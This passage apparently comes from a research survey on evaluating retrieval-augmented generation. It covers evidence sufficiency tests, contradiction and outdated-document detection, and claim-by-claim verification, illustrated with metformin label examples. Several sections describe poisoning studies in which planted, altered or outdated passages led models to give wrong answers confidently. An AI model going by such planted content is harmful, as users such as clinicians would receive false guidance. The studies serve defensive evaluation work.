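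SQuAD 2.0 is the closest test for the metformin question because people wrote its unanswerable questions about each passage, often reusing the passage's words. P2 mentions metformin and eGFR, so the content reader would match much of the clinician's question, and the span reader could mistake "below 30" for an answer. RINSE did worst on SQuAD 2.0, and GPT-6 Luna had its largest lead there, so a strong language model is probably the safer rater for passages like P2 that are on topic but don't contain the answer.

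### Hidden cues in sufficiency tests

Testing a sufficiency check requires creating insufficient cases, and the way they are created can reveal their label. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this on SQuAD 2.0 with a check that only measures how many of the question's words appear in the passage. It scored 0.993 when the unanswerable questions were unrelated to the passage, but only 0.573, close to chance, when people had written them about the passage. Testing only with unrelated questions would therefore make counting words appear to solve the problem.

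The number of passages can also be a cue, because deleting a needed passage makes the insufficient set smaller. On IIRC, where each question comes with its own set of passages, passage count alone scored 0.891. This cue may have inflated RINSE's result. On the 414 IIRC pairs with equal numbers of passages, RINSE scored 0.773 instead of 0.926, about the same as GPT-6 Luna's 0.774.

Replacing the needed passage with a distractor keeps the number of passages equal but creates another cue, because the distractor usually shares fewer words with the question. In HotpotQA, another set of questions that need several passages, the distractors contained a median of 4.6% of the question's words, weighted by rarity, compared with 44.8% for the passages they replaced. A check that used only the worst-matching passage scored 0.941, above RINSE's 0.853. Among pairs that tied on this cue, RINSE scored 0.776.

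Chen and colleagues combine several steps rather than recommending a single fix. They build both halves of most pairs around the same question or the same passages, measure how well trivial checks score, and then score the serious methods again on pairs whose halves match on a known cue. Each control removes only one cue, so others can remain. A classifier that read the HotpotQA passages without the question still scored 0.743 after the same 20 passages were added to both halves.

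Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) ran into the same problem in *SURE-RAG*. Their evaluator reads the question, the passages and a proposed answer, then labels the answer as supported, refuted or lacking sufficient evidence. In a pilot on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, a check based on word overlap alone scored 1.4 times as high as the evaluator. They treated the pilot as a warning and built a new test from HotpotQA. On that test, the average F1 over the three labels was 0.61 for the overlap check and 0.90 for the evaluator.

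That test also showed why scoring passages separately is not enough. Qiu and colleagues' evaluator scores how strongly each passage supports or refutes the answer, then learns to combine the scores. When they kept only the strongest score for each label, the result fell to 0.59, because one supportive passage can hide a missing step.

GPT-4o scored 0.73 on the new test, well behind SURE-RAG. But on HaluBench, which has longer and more natural answers, GPT-4o scored 0.74 at detecting unsafe answers and SURE-RAG scored only 0.33. A high score on artificial gaps is weak evidence that an evaluator will notice when real search results are missing information.

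### Turning a gap into a new search

*FAIR-RAG* (Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) uses a checklist to identify what the system should search for next, which a score or a yes-or-no verdict doesn't do. A language model lists the findings that the question requires, records which ones the passages confirm, and lists the remaining gaps. The evidence counts as sufficient only if no gaps remain. Otherwise, a second prompt turns the gaps into one to four new queries, using the confirmed facts to make them more specific.

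In one example, the task is to compare the architecture of the building that houses the *Mona Lisa* with that of the London museum that has the Rosetta Stone. The first search identifies the Louvre and the British Museum but finds nothing about their architectural styles. The checklist marks both styles as missing, and the next round searches for each museum's architecture by name.

For the metformin question, the result depends largely on how the model words the checklist. If the required finding is "the kidney limit for metformin", P2 supplies it, and the system stops with the wrong evidence. If it is "the label's advice on starting metformin at an eGFR of 38", none of P1, P2 and P3 supplies it, and a search for that advice should find P4.

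The published prompt increases the risk of stopping too early. It instructs the model to draw logical inferences from strong clues, such as nationality from a place of birth, and adds: "Do not use weak phrases like 'it does not explicitly state.'" This may help with trivia, but on a drug label it encourages the model to infer "allowed" from "not contraindicated," which the evaluator should catch. A builder working in medicine or law should remove that instruction and require a passage that states the rule.

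With Llama-3-8B-Instruct running every step, FAIR-RAG's F1 score on HotpotQA rose from 0.398 with one round of searching to 0.447 with two, and a third round did not raise it further. The best earlier iterative system scored 0.370. A separate language model judged the sufficiency verdicts correct 83.2% of the time on MuSiQue and 72.0% on HotpotQA, but only 54.4% on TriviaQA, which has simpler questions. The judge was told to accept evidence that was good enough for the main question, while the checklist required every finding, so the different standards may explain some of the disagreement.

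Aghajani Asl and colleagues also examined 200 wrong answers. They traced 24.5% to the sufficiency check, which had misread the evidence or ended the search too soon. Another 32.5% came from failed retrieval, often because the collection didn't contain the information. More queries can't retrieve information that isn't there, and each round uses more computing. After three rounds, FAIR-RAG writes an answer even if gaps remain. Aghajani Asl and colleagues say they instruct the generator to state when the evidence is insufficient, but the answer prompt in their appendix has no such instruction.

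A smaller trained model can also identify gaps. In *S2G-RAG*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter judge to describe each gap in a fixed format: the kind of information missing, the person or thing it concerns, the attribute needed and a short description. Software then adds that person or thing and the attribute to the original question to form the next query. The training examples came from real searches in progress, including their repetition and distractors, and GPT-4o-mini labeled them.

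On HotpotQA, S2G-RAG matched the reference answer exactly 43.3% of the time. An earlier system, whose critic only accepted or rejected a provisional answer, scored 32.7% with the same generator and keyword search. The gap descriptions may not explain the whole improvement, because S2G-RAG also reduces the retrieved documents to their most useful sentences.

Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG*, describe a Google product in which an evaluator reads the passages together with a rough draft and names whatever is missing. In their example, a doctor asks about a patient's discharge medicines, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds nothing on allergies, so the evaluator suggests searching for "rashes" or "adverse events". The full system answered 90.1% of questions correctly on FramesQA, a set of multi-step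 questions, while choosing among four document collections. Rashtchian and Juan report no run without the evaluator, so we don't know how much the evaluator contributed to that result.

If the second search in the example also finds nothing, the patient may have had no reaction, or the record may be incomplete. The paper doesn't discuss this ambiguity. The evaluator can report that the passages don't mention an allergic reaction, but the answer shouldn't turn that into "no allergic reactions".

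### Questions the passages answer only in part

Joren and colleagues' definition applies to the question as a whole. Passages that cover only two parts of a three-part question are insufficient, even though the user could still get two good answers from them. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) tested what models do in this situation by scoring each part separately.

The pilot used five three-part questions on immigration, study abroad and software. Each came with six versions of the reference material: one covering everything, three covering a single part, and two covering two parts. Mohammadi tried to include a tempting inference in the incomplete versions. For example, one included the facts that migrants must pay a health surcharge and that their dependants have the same entitlement to care, but left out what the surcharge covers. A model might conclude that paying it makes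 care free for the whole family.

When the models were not told to stay within the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims for 71% of the parts the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. Mohammadi then added one sentence telling them to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover a part. The rates fell to 0% for Haiku and 6% for Llama, but Llama also began to withhold answers to 7% of the parts the material did cover.

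These results look far better than those of Chen and colleagues' 12 generators, although Llama 3.1 8B is no larger than several of them. The test material probably explains much of the difference. Mohammadi's was short and usually omitted a whole topic, while Chen and colleagues included near misses and much larger sets of passages. Mohammadi also cites earlier work in which an instruction to abstain helped when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. With only 30 cases, all written by one person, the pilot can't show that one sentence would be enough in a working system.

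Most of the remaining errors were answers that overstated the material. For example, "Many job sites prohibit bots" became "no", and a typical language-test score became a requirement. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged its own answers to covered parts, it flagged 2% for an added or strengthened claim. Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 17% of the same answers.

Scoring by part also suits the clinician's question. Suppose the clinician asks at what eGFR the label contraindicates metformin and whether a patient with an eGFR of 38 may start it. The system can answer the first part from P1, P2 and P3, using the current limit of 30. It should say that these passages contain no advice on starting at 38, then search again to answer the second part. If it finds P4, the passages are enough to answer both parts.

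## Finding passages that contradict each other or are out of date

A search can return everything needed to answer a question along with a passage that gives a different answer. This is common on the open web. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites research in which 57% of web queries retrieved paragraphs that contradicted each other. The generator may not mention the contradiction. In *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models contradictory documents, and many relied on one source and ignored the rest, but the test had only three such questions in each of two languages.

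### Kinds of conflict

Passages can contradict each other or what the model learned in training. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) calls these context-context and context-memory conflicts. An evaluator can find conflicts between passages by comparing their text, but to find a conflict with the model's training, it also needs the model's own answer. *ConflictRAG* (2026) describes a system in which the model answers once without the passages and once with them, and then compares the two answers.

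If the answers differ, either could be wrong. *Don't Pick a Winner* found that the difference was larger when the passage was wrong, but did not depend on whether the model's own knowledge was right.

A document can also conflict with a later version that replaced it, as with restated financial figures and overruled court decisions. The older text may have been correct when it was written. P1 and P4 conflict in the same way, even though they are labels for different metformin products, because FDA's 2016 change made P1's limits obsolete.

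*CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a study of workplace policies, defines a contradiction more strictly. Two clauses contradict each other if some situation falls under both and no single course of action can satisfy both. A leave policy for faculty doesn't conflict with a stricter one for temporary staff, because no employee falls under both.

By that definition, P1 and P4 don't contradict each other, because a clinician can satisfy both by not starting metformin for the man with an eGFR of 38 and a serum creatinine of 1.9 mg/dL. But the passages differ on whether the drug is contraindicated for him, which matters if the clinician has a good reason to prescribe it. The definition works for checking whether employees can obey every rule, but an evaluator that has to report a drug's status must also compare the stated facts.

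### How well language models find contradictions

Gokul and colleagues tested language models as context validators, meaning evaluators that read a whole set of retrieved documents and look for contradictions. They started with documents from HotpotQA and used Claude 3 Sonnet to create contradictions of three types:

- **Within one document:** the model picks a sentence, reverses it and writes a paragraph that continues from the reversed version. The software adds this text to the original document.
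- **Between two documents:** the software puts the new text into the set as a separate document.
- **Conditional:** the model writes three documents that can't all be true, although any two of them can. For example, a family always holidays in the tropics in winter, it skis every winter, and it takes only one holiday a year.

P1 and P4 are closest to the conditional type, with the patient's record as the third document.

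The final test had 1,867 sets of documents, and 62.5% of them contained a contradiction. The models had to detect whether a set contained one, classify its type, and locate the documents involved. The location scores below are Jaccard similarities, which divide the number of documents the model correctly named by the number that it named, that were in conflict, or both. A perfect score is 1.

| Model and prompt | Detect: accuracy | Detect: share of contradictions found | Classify: accuracy | Locate, told the type | Locate, not told |
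|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, direct | 53.9% | 29.6% | 40.1% | 0.582 | 0.562 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, step by step | 71.0% | 56.6% | 36.8% | 0.551 | 0.624 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, direct | 39.5% | 3.6% | 27.8% | 0.521 | 0.577 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, step by step | 57.8% | 34.4% | 28.2% | 0.573 | 0.500 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, direct | 67.9% | 53.5% | 30.8% | 0.727 | 0.547 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 49.7% | 19.8% | 24.5% | 0.712 | 0.541 |
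| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 38.0% | 1.0% | 32.8% | 0.395 | 0.353 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, step by step | 48.2% | 30.1% | 39.9% | 0.397 | 0.336 |

Only two of the eight combinations detected contradictions more accurately than answering "yes" every time, which would have been right 62.5% of the time. In classification, always choosing "within one document" would have scored about 42%, higher than any of the models. When the three larger models reported a contradiction, they were right at least 90% of the time. A warning from such a validator therefore deserves attention, but the lack of a warning is only weak evidence that there is no contradiction.

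The models tested are old, and some of their misses may be due to faults in the test. Human annotators recognised only 17 of 40 conditional contradictions, and Gokul and colleagues print one example in which the first two documents are identical.

Sami and colleagues got much better results with GPT-5.1, partly because they didn't ask it to search a whole collection at once. They used personnel policies from a local government and a university, and wrote 100 and 50 contradictions into them. The local government's 1,755 clauses form more than 1.5 million pairs, so their system narrows the search in steps:

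1. A language model adds a sentence to each clause stating what it does and whom it covers.
2. The software finds similar clauses. To rank them, it also uses a made-up clause that would contradict the original.
3. A cheap model screens the pairs and keeps any that might conflict.
4. A stronger model judges each remaining pair, along with the five clauses before and after each clause in its own document.

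GPT-5.1 found 76 of the 100 contradictions in the local government's policies and raised 5 false alarms. When it was not shown the surrounding clauses, it found 81 but raised 29 false alarms, often because the next clause contained an exception to the rule. It judged 490 pairs in 73 seconds. An entailment model used in its place found 62 contradictions and raised 41 false alarms.

Giving the judge search tools lowered its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.840 to 0.690 on the same policies. Sami and colleagues suggest that the extra text gave the model unrelated information it could use to explain a conflict away. For this task, an evaluator agent may do better with a fixed amount of context than when it can search for more.

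The count of false alarms is somewhat too low, because it leaves out many wrong pairings that involved an inserted clause. But the system also found five contradictions that were already in real policies, three at the university and two in a federal personnel manual. One concerned the name of the form for reporting discrimination.

The two studies differ on which contradictions are hardest to find. Gokul and colleagues' models found up to 89.3% of contradictions between two documents but at most 45.6% of those within one. Sami and colleagues' models, tested on the local government's policies, found 82–94% of contradictions within a document but only 55–59% of those between documents. Wording probably explains part of the difference. Gokul and colleagues' reversed sentences could stay close to the originals, whereas Sami and colleagues rewrote clauses in the vocabulary of the other policy.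 P1 and P4 also share little vocabulary on the point where they contradict each other.

### Checking when documents arrive and when the system retrieves them

*Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes a system that checks for conflicts at ingestion, when a document enters the collection, and again at retrieval. At ingestion, the system compares each new passage with up to 30 of its nearest neighbours, skipping those from the same file and those below a set similarity. GPT-4o-mini then checks each remaining pair for a conflict. If it reports one, the system holds the new passage back until a person chooses to keep the old passage, replace it with the new one, keep both with a tag that marks the disagreement, or write a replacement.

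Zahweh and colleagues tested this on 100 documents, each in an original and a revised version. In each revised version, two of the five passages gave a wrong answer to a known question. Checking 860 passages took 617 judge calls, or 0.72 per passage. It produced 173 items for a person to review, including 7 false alarms. This is about one item for every five passages, though an ordinary collection would probably contain far fewer contradictions.

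At retrieval, the system compares the top five passages in pairs, which took 9.7 judge calls per question. At that rate, 64 questions take about as many calls as checking the whole collection once. When the system finds a conflict, it still answers but attaches a warning, so the reader has to resolve the conflict. It gave warnings for 80.6% of the affected questions where the top five passages contained both versions of the fact, and for 14.5% of the questions where none of the top five passages conflicted.

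The ingestion check greatly reduced how often altered passages reached the generator. Of the 500 test questions, 200 concerned an altered passage. An altered passage was among the top five for 85% of those 200 without the check and 18% with it. This reduction is a best case, because Zahweh and colleagues simulated a reviewer who resolved every true conflict correctly.

The effect on the answers was much smaller. With the check, accuracy on the 200 questions rose from 61.0% to 63.5%, which was not a statistically significant change. Accuracy was 66.5% when the collection had no altered documents. Even without the check, only 3.5% of answers repeated the false value. Many of the substituted names were implausible, so the generator could reject them. A plausible but outdated dose might do more harm.

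The simulated reviewer always kept the original version, which would be the wrong policy for metformin. If P1 entered the collection first, keeping it would exclude P4. The reviewer therefore has to know the subject, or at least where to check which label is current.

The ingestion judge also misses conflicts. It found 78.7% of those it received from the test documents and 67.4% of a set of real contradictions between Wikipedia passages. Some of the Wikipedia pairs were not similar enough to reach the judge, so the full check would have caught only 59.5%. In the test documents, the judge typically missed pairs that differed in a single name or number. It mentioned the difference but classified it as immaterial, even though on a drug label such a number may be the dose.

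A builder can't fix this by adjusting the confidence threshold. The system accepted any verdict with a confidence above 0.40, but on two sets of sentence pairs, the judge's confidence was always between 0.85 and 0.99 when it found a conflict.

### Scoring the consistency of a collection

*A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (González and Díaz, 2026) scores the collection, the retrieved passages and the answer separately, which could help an auditor who wants to know how much conflict a collection contains before anyone asks a question.

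For the collection, a language model first extracts facts in the form (document, entity, relation, value), such as (document 1, Spain, capital, Madrid). An entity and relation are in conflict if two documents give them different values. If *K* is the set of all entity–relation pairs and *C* is the set of those in conflict, the inter-document consistency degree is

*IeDCD* = 1 − |*C*| / |*K*|.

The model also rates the quality of each document *d* from 0 to 1, looking at properties such as clarity and completeness. The average over *N* documents is the intra-document normalized integrity:

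*IaDNI* = (1/*N*) Σ *Q*(*d*).

Corpus consistency combines the two, with equal weights in González and Díaz's tests:

*CC* = 0.5 × *IeDCD* + 0.5 × *IaDNI*.

For a question that retrieves *k* passages with similarity scores *s*₁ to *s*ₖ, the framework reports the highest score, the mean and the variance:

*SS*₁ = max *s*ᵢ

*SS*μ = (1/*k*) Σ *s*ᵢ

*SS*σ = (1/*k*) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *SS*μ)²

Finally, an LLM judge *J* reads the question *q*, the answer *a* and the retrieved passages *R*. It gives an answer consistency score, *ACS* = *J*(*q*, *a*, *R*), from 0 to 1, with a written explanation. The score drops if the passages don't support the answer or if one of them contradicts it.

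González and Díaz asked the same 25 questions of four small collections. The table gives the average *SS*μ and *ACS* over those questions.

| Collection | *IaDNI* | *IeDCD* | *CC* | *SS*μ | *ACS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five clean documents | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.910 | 0.871 | 0.984 |
| The same five, plus copies with false values | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.870 | 0.884 | 0.878 |
| Five documents with damaged text | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.615 | 0.846 | 0.932 |
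| Twenty documents of all these kinds, including some both false and damaged | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.720 | 0.865 | 0.924 |

The collection with false copies had the highest average similarity and the lowest answer consistency. A passage with a false value is still about the right subject, so similarity scores don't reveal the error.

In four cases from that collection, the answer was correct but one of the passages contradicted it. For example, one answer gave the correct speed of light, but a passage gave 250,000 km/s. A test that checked only the answer would have passed all four. The judge gave each case a score of 0.41 and identified the conflicting statement. The explanation is more useful than the score because an auditor can use it to find the document that needs correcting. González and Díaz did not compare the judge's scores with independent human ratings.

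Corpus consistency can mislead an auditor who is looking for contradictions. The 20-document collection had 148 conflicts but scored 0.720, higher than the damaged collection, which had none and scored 0.615. *IeDCD* and the list of conflicting facts are more useful, though *IeDCD* can also be falsely reassuring. It was 0.93 even when every clean document had a false copy, because most of the facts in the copies were unchanged.

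The method would probably miss the conflict between P1 and P4. It compares values only when the entity and relation match, ignoring capitalization and accents. "Creatinine limit" and "eGFR limit" are different relations, so it would not compare their values.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

A fact that several passages repeat can still be wrong, because they may all have copied it from one source. If ten websites copy a wrong dose, a majority vote picks that dose. Asking several models doesn't help when they read the same passages. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports that when planted passages filled the context, three models from different vendors had an agreement score of 0.96 and were wrong 99% of the time.

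A single wrong passage can cause the opposite problem. If it is the only one that offers an answer, nothing else in the search results conflicts with it. Setiawan (2026) tested this in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* with three small models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. In one condition, none of the five passages contained the answer. In another, Setiawan replaced the correct answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one and added four passages without an answer. For a question about who sang a particular song, "Tami Lynn" became "Anne Archer".

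The models were prompted to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information. When the answer was missing, they answered at most about 1% of questions. With the altered passage, they answered 41.6% on average, and one model answered 74.3% on one dataset. In 63% of those answers, the models repeated the false name or value. Asking them to reason about the evidence first reduced the answer rate only to 37.8%.

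The instruction asks whether there is enough evidence, and an altered passage appears to provide it. A sufficiency check has the same weakness.

Setiawan also compared each answer with the one the model gave without passages, and made the system abstain if the two clearly differed. The answer rate with an altered passage fell to 13.3%, but the rate when all the passages were good also fell, from 79.3% to 33.4%. The answers given without passages were a poor standard of comparison because the models correctly answered only 12.0% of the questions in the altered-passage test that way. Checking against a second, independent source would avoid this problem, though Setiawan did not test this.

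### Settling a conflict by date and authority

Larger models know more, but they may still give up a correct answer when they read an outdated document. For *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which an official source had reversed earlier guidance. They then added one outdated document to questions that a model had answered correctly on its own. GPT-5.5 got 74 of 83 such medical questions wrong.

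Telling a model to follow a retrieved document over its own knowledge can make outdated passages more harmful. When Ahmed and colleagues showed models an outdated document without this instruction, it overturned 37% of a Qwen model's correct answers and 30% of a Llama model's. With the instruction, the figures rose to 75% and 66%. Builders often include this instruction to keep answers grounded, so they need to remove outdated passages before the generator reads them.

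Similarity does not help find the current version of a passage. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) gives the example of a service that moves from port 8000 to port 8080. Changing one number alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does, so contradictions were on average more similar to the original than rephrased duplicates were. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes the same point about a policy that changes from 30 days to 60. It also cites VersionRAG, a system that tracks document versions, which answered 90% of questions correctly on a test of changing documents, compared with 58% for plain RAG.

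Adding dates to the passages helps less than one might expect. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 outdated recommendations and changed only the date of the question, so that the same text was valid in one version and superseded in the other. The models' answers changed little. But if the prompt stated when the recommendation had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47, and in all 50 when the information was in a table. Smaller models improved less.

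Ranking newer documents higher also reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 points when the dates were accurate. When the dates are wrong, this ranking can favour the outdated document.

P1 and P4 disagree about whether metformin is contraindicated for the man with a creatinine of 1.9 mg/dL and an eGFR of 38, so a vote between them is a tie. If the collection also holds four old labels from other manufacturers with the same creatinine limits, the vote is five to one in favor of P1. Adding P2 gives P4 some support, but P2 and P4 come from the same label and should count as one source.

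The evaluator can't choose between the passages by publisher either, because both come from labels filed with FDA. The newer date favours P4, but the evaluator can't safely rely on date alone, because a web page from 2026 could repeat the old limits. FDA's 2016 announcement is the deciding evidence, because FDA has authority over the labels and ordered the change. The evaluator should remove P1, or mark it as no longer valid since that change, and send P4 to the generator.

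An automatic check could easily miss this conflict. Zahweh and colleagues' retrieval judge, for example, reports a conflict only if two passages give incompatible values for the same attribute in the same period, and P1 and P4 differ in both. Tracking the versions of each document might not help, because the labels belong to different products. It is safer for whoever maintains the collection to record when P1 stopped applying and what replaced it.

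An auditor can then test whether an agent respects such records. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) does this with a contract, a machine-readable list of the sources an agent may use, the checks it must make and the time limit that applies. A person reviews the contract, and software compares it with the agent's recorded searches and citations. Suppose the question is whether an employee could have known on 5 March that a customer might leave. If the agent relies on a report from 12 March, its answer may fit the facts, but the employee couldn't have read the report by then. GroundEval records this as a horizon violation. It also records a violation if the employee had no permission to open the source.

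The adjusted score is

*S* = (*w*ₐ × answer score + *w*ₜ × trajectory score) × (1 − *v*)²,

where the trajectory score measures whether the agent followed a valid path to its evidence and *v* is the rate of violations. For questions about what someone could have known, *w*ₐ is 0.4 and *w*ₜ is 0.6. A violation rate of 50% cuts the score to a quarter.

GroundEval also tests whether an agent looked in the right places before reporting that something doesn't exist. In one case, an agent reported that nobody had created a certain page. The page did exist, but the agent had never opened it. Two LLM judges rated the response 0.90 and 0.85, while GroundEval gave it an answer score of 0 and an adjusted score of 0.191. The comparison is a little unfair, because the judges were given only the question and the response. A judge with the search record might have caught the error.

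The time limit excludes sources that are too new, so it would stop an agent from using P4 to decide what a clinician could have known in 2010, but not from using P1 today. To prevent that, the contract has to exclude P1 explicitly, which again requires someone to have recorded that P1's limits no longer apply.

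## Checking each claim against the passages

After the evaluator removes P1 and passes P4 to the generator, the draft can still misstate P4, for example by dropping the "not" in "not recommended". To catch such errors, the evaluator splits the hidden draft into claims, restores any context a claim lost in the split, matches each claim to the passages, and gives a verdict.

### Splitting the draft and restoring context

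A sentence often contains several claims, and the passages may support only some of them. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search, therefore splits answers into single claims and leaves out headings and transitions because they contain no claims to check.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe a splitter called Claimify. It takes one sentence at a time, with the user's question and the neighbouring sentences as context, and a language model works through three steps:

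1. It drops anything that nobody could check, such as an opinion.
2. It looks for words or grammar with more than one possible meaning. If readers would probably agree on the meaning, it rewrites the sentence to make that clear. Otherwise it sets the sentence aside.
3. It splits the sentence into claims and adds missing context in brackets. "John has called for peace" may become "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets mark what the model inferred.

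The first step prevents unfair penalties. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that a splitter that treats all text as checkable will also extract examples and hypotheticals, which no source could confirm. In a small live test in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026), 170 of 194 extracted claims were remarks about what the context lacked. Such a remark may be honest, but it needs a sufficiency check because no single passage will state what the others leave out.

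The second step needs care when the evaluator decides what a user will see. Claimify sets aside a whole ambiguous sentence even if part of it is clear. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) similarly allows sentences that can't stand alone to be set aside. If the software then checks only the claims on its list, any sentence set aside reaches the user unchecked. A builder should send such sentences back for rewriting.

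Splitters can also miss claims or invent them. Metropolitansky and Larson compared four methods on answers from Microsoft Copilot. With VeriScore, 99.2% of the claims followed from the original text, but they covered only 56.1% of its checkable content. DnD covered 92.2% of that content, but only 89.1% of its claims followed from the text. Claimify came close to the best on both measures, with 99.0% of its claims following from the text and 87.6% of the checkable content covered. GPT-4o did both the splitting and most of the grading, although people checked samples.

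An evaluator can reach the opposite verdict on a claim if the claim is separated from its context. Suppose a podcast about electric vehicles mentions John Smith's support for government regulations, and the splitter reduces this to "John Smith supports government regulations". A search may find that Smith opposes regulation of healthcare, and the evaluator may then reject a claim that was accurate in context. Metropolitansky and Larson compared extracted claims with versions that had all their context restored, searching Google for evidence on both. The verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.0% of claims, depending on the splitter.

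The metformin answer carries the same risk. "Starting metformin is not recommended" looks like a close match for P4, but the claim has to include the eGFR range it applies to. Without that range, it is wrong for a patient with an eGFR of 60, because NIDDK reports that doctors can start the drug when eGFR is above 45.

### Matching claims to passages and giving a verdict

Wyvern, a system that writes technical reports, checks claims in two stages (Motetti, Guandalino and colleagues, *Wyvern*, 2026). A language model first compares each claim with summaries of the sources cited for it. If the summaries don't seem to support the claim, the model reads the full text and decides again. Another agent then corrects or deletes the claims that failed. Starting with summaries saves computing, but the second stage can only catch claims that the first wrongly rejected. If a summary omits an exception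 and so appears to support a wrong claim, the model never reads the full text.

The evaluator then returns one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or not established. A claim that the passages don't establish may still be true.

Other systems define their labels differently, so an auditor has to read the definitions before comparing figures. *Peerify* (2026), which tests claims from peer reviews against the reviewed paper, uses "not supported" both for claims the paper contradicts and for content demonstrably absent from it. It also uses "partially supported" for claims that omit a condition or caveat. That label would suit the metformin claim without its range.

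Users need to know about contradictions as well as support. In *eTracer*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people to decide which sentences of an answer they would cite unchanged. Participants correctly rejected 27.9% of the sentences that a source contradicted when they saw only the answer and its sources, 23.4% when the software also highlighted supporting text, and 51.9% when it highlighted contradicting text too. The small drop with supporting highlights alone could be due to chance. The highlights came from human labels, so a real evaluator, which makes mistakes, would probably help less.

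Some passages may support a claim while others contradict it. Jenkins and Cardei give the example of a claim that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed by a certain date. One revision of a Wikipedia paragraph supports it with a count of 40,625, and another contradicts it with 40,627. Their system collects passages that score above a threshold for support in one group and those that score above a threshold for contradiction in another. If only one group has passages, the system returns that group's verdict, and if both are empty, it abstains. If both have passages, it compares the highest score in each, and by default even a tiny difference decides the verdict.

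That rule would be risky if P1 were still in the collection, because the verdict on whether metformin is contraindicated could depend on which label's wording scored higher. An evaluator for clinicians should report that the labels conflict.

If the splitter has cut a statement into parts, the software has to combine the verdicts on those parts. *DecomposeRL* (2026) gives a cautious rule. The statement is supported only if the evidence confirms every part, and refuted if the evidence contradicts any part. Otherwise, the verdict is "not enough information".

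### Claims that are too large or too small

Suppose a draft states that the label contraindicates metformin below an eGFR of 30 and advises against starting it between 30 and 60. The first half is right, but the upper limit in the second half should be 45. If the evaluator gives one verdict for the whole sentence, it may accept the error because most of the sentence matches P4, or reject the correct half along with the error.

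Splitting a sentence into claims that are too small can introduce an error. For example, the FDA told manufacturers to advise stopping metformin at or before a scan that uses iodinated contrast dye if the patient's eGFR is between 30 and 60. If the split drops the scan, the claim becomes "stop metformin if the eGFR is between 30 and 60", which would take many patients off a drug they can use. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) addresses this by scoring the evidence again against the full claim after the split. A builder can do something similar by checking the original sentence as well as its parts.

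It is also unclear where splitting should stop. Metropolitansky and Larson start with "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which splits sensibly into one claim per state. But a splitter could go on to extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Trivial claims like these raise the score without improving the answer. If an answer has four claims and one is unsupported, 75% are supported. Splitting one of the supported claims into five trivial ones raises the figure to seven out of eight, or 87.5%.

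The best number of facts per claim depends on the checker. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) found that when the checkers were given retrieved passages, Llama 3 8B was most confident about claims with one fact, while a smaller T5 model trained for fact-checking was most confident about claims with four.

Lu and colleagues then trained a splitter to produce claims of whatever size made the checker most confident. On claims from Perplexity with two or four facts, accuracy rose by an average of 12 points. On ChatGPT claims of the same sizes, confidence rose in all or nearly all of the six comparisons, but accuracy was below that of the best earlier splitter in every one. A builder should therefore choose the claim size by measuring accuracy on labelled examples. Chu and colleagues check whole sentences instead, because splitting adds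 errors and people read in sentences.

### Four kinds of check

Consider two possible drafts for the clinician:

- "Starting metformin at an eGFR of 38 is not recommended."
- "Starting metformin at an eGFR of 38 is recommended."

P4 supports the correct draft and contradicts the other, so a useful check has to separate them.

**Word overlap and embedding similarity.** Suppose P4 contains every word of the correct draft except "38". Nine of the draft's ten words then match, so it scores 0.90. The wrong draft matches on eight of its nine words and scores 0.89, so no sensible cut-off would accept the correct draft and reject the wrong one.

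Embeddings change little when a number in a sentence changes, and the same is true when the sentence is negated. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a close paraphrase. Nine embedding models gave the negation a similarity of 0.93 to 0.97, and eight of them rated it closer to the original than the paraphrase was. This example is worse than average, since the paraphrase was closer in 77% of cases across the sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent. But the evaluator usually has no paraphrase to compare with, only a similarity score that is high whether the draft restates the passage or negates it.

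Systems still use such scores. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) scores a claim *c* in the answer to a question *x* as

*R*(*c*) = max over passages *d* of max(0, sim(*x*, *d*) × sim(*c*, *d*)).

The two metformin drafts have the same question and passages, so only sim(*c*, *d*) can differ, and a missing "not" changes it very little.

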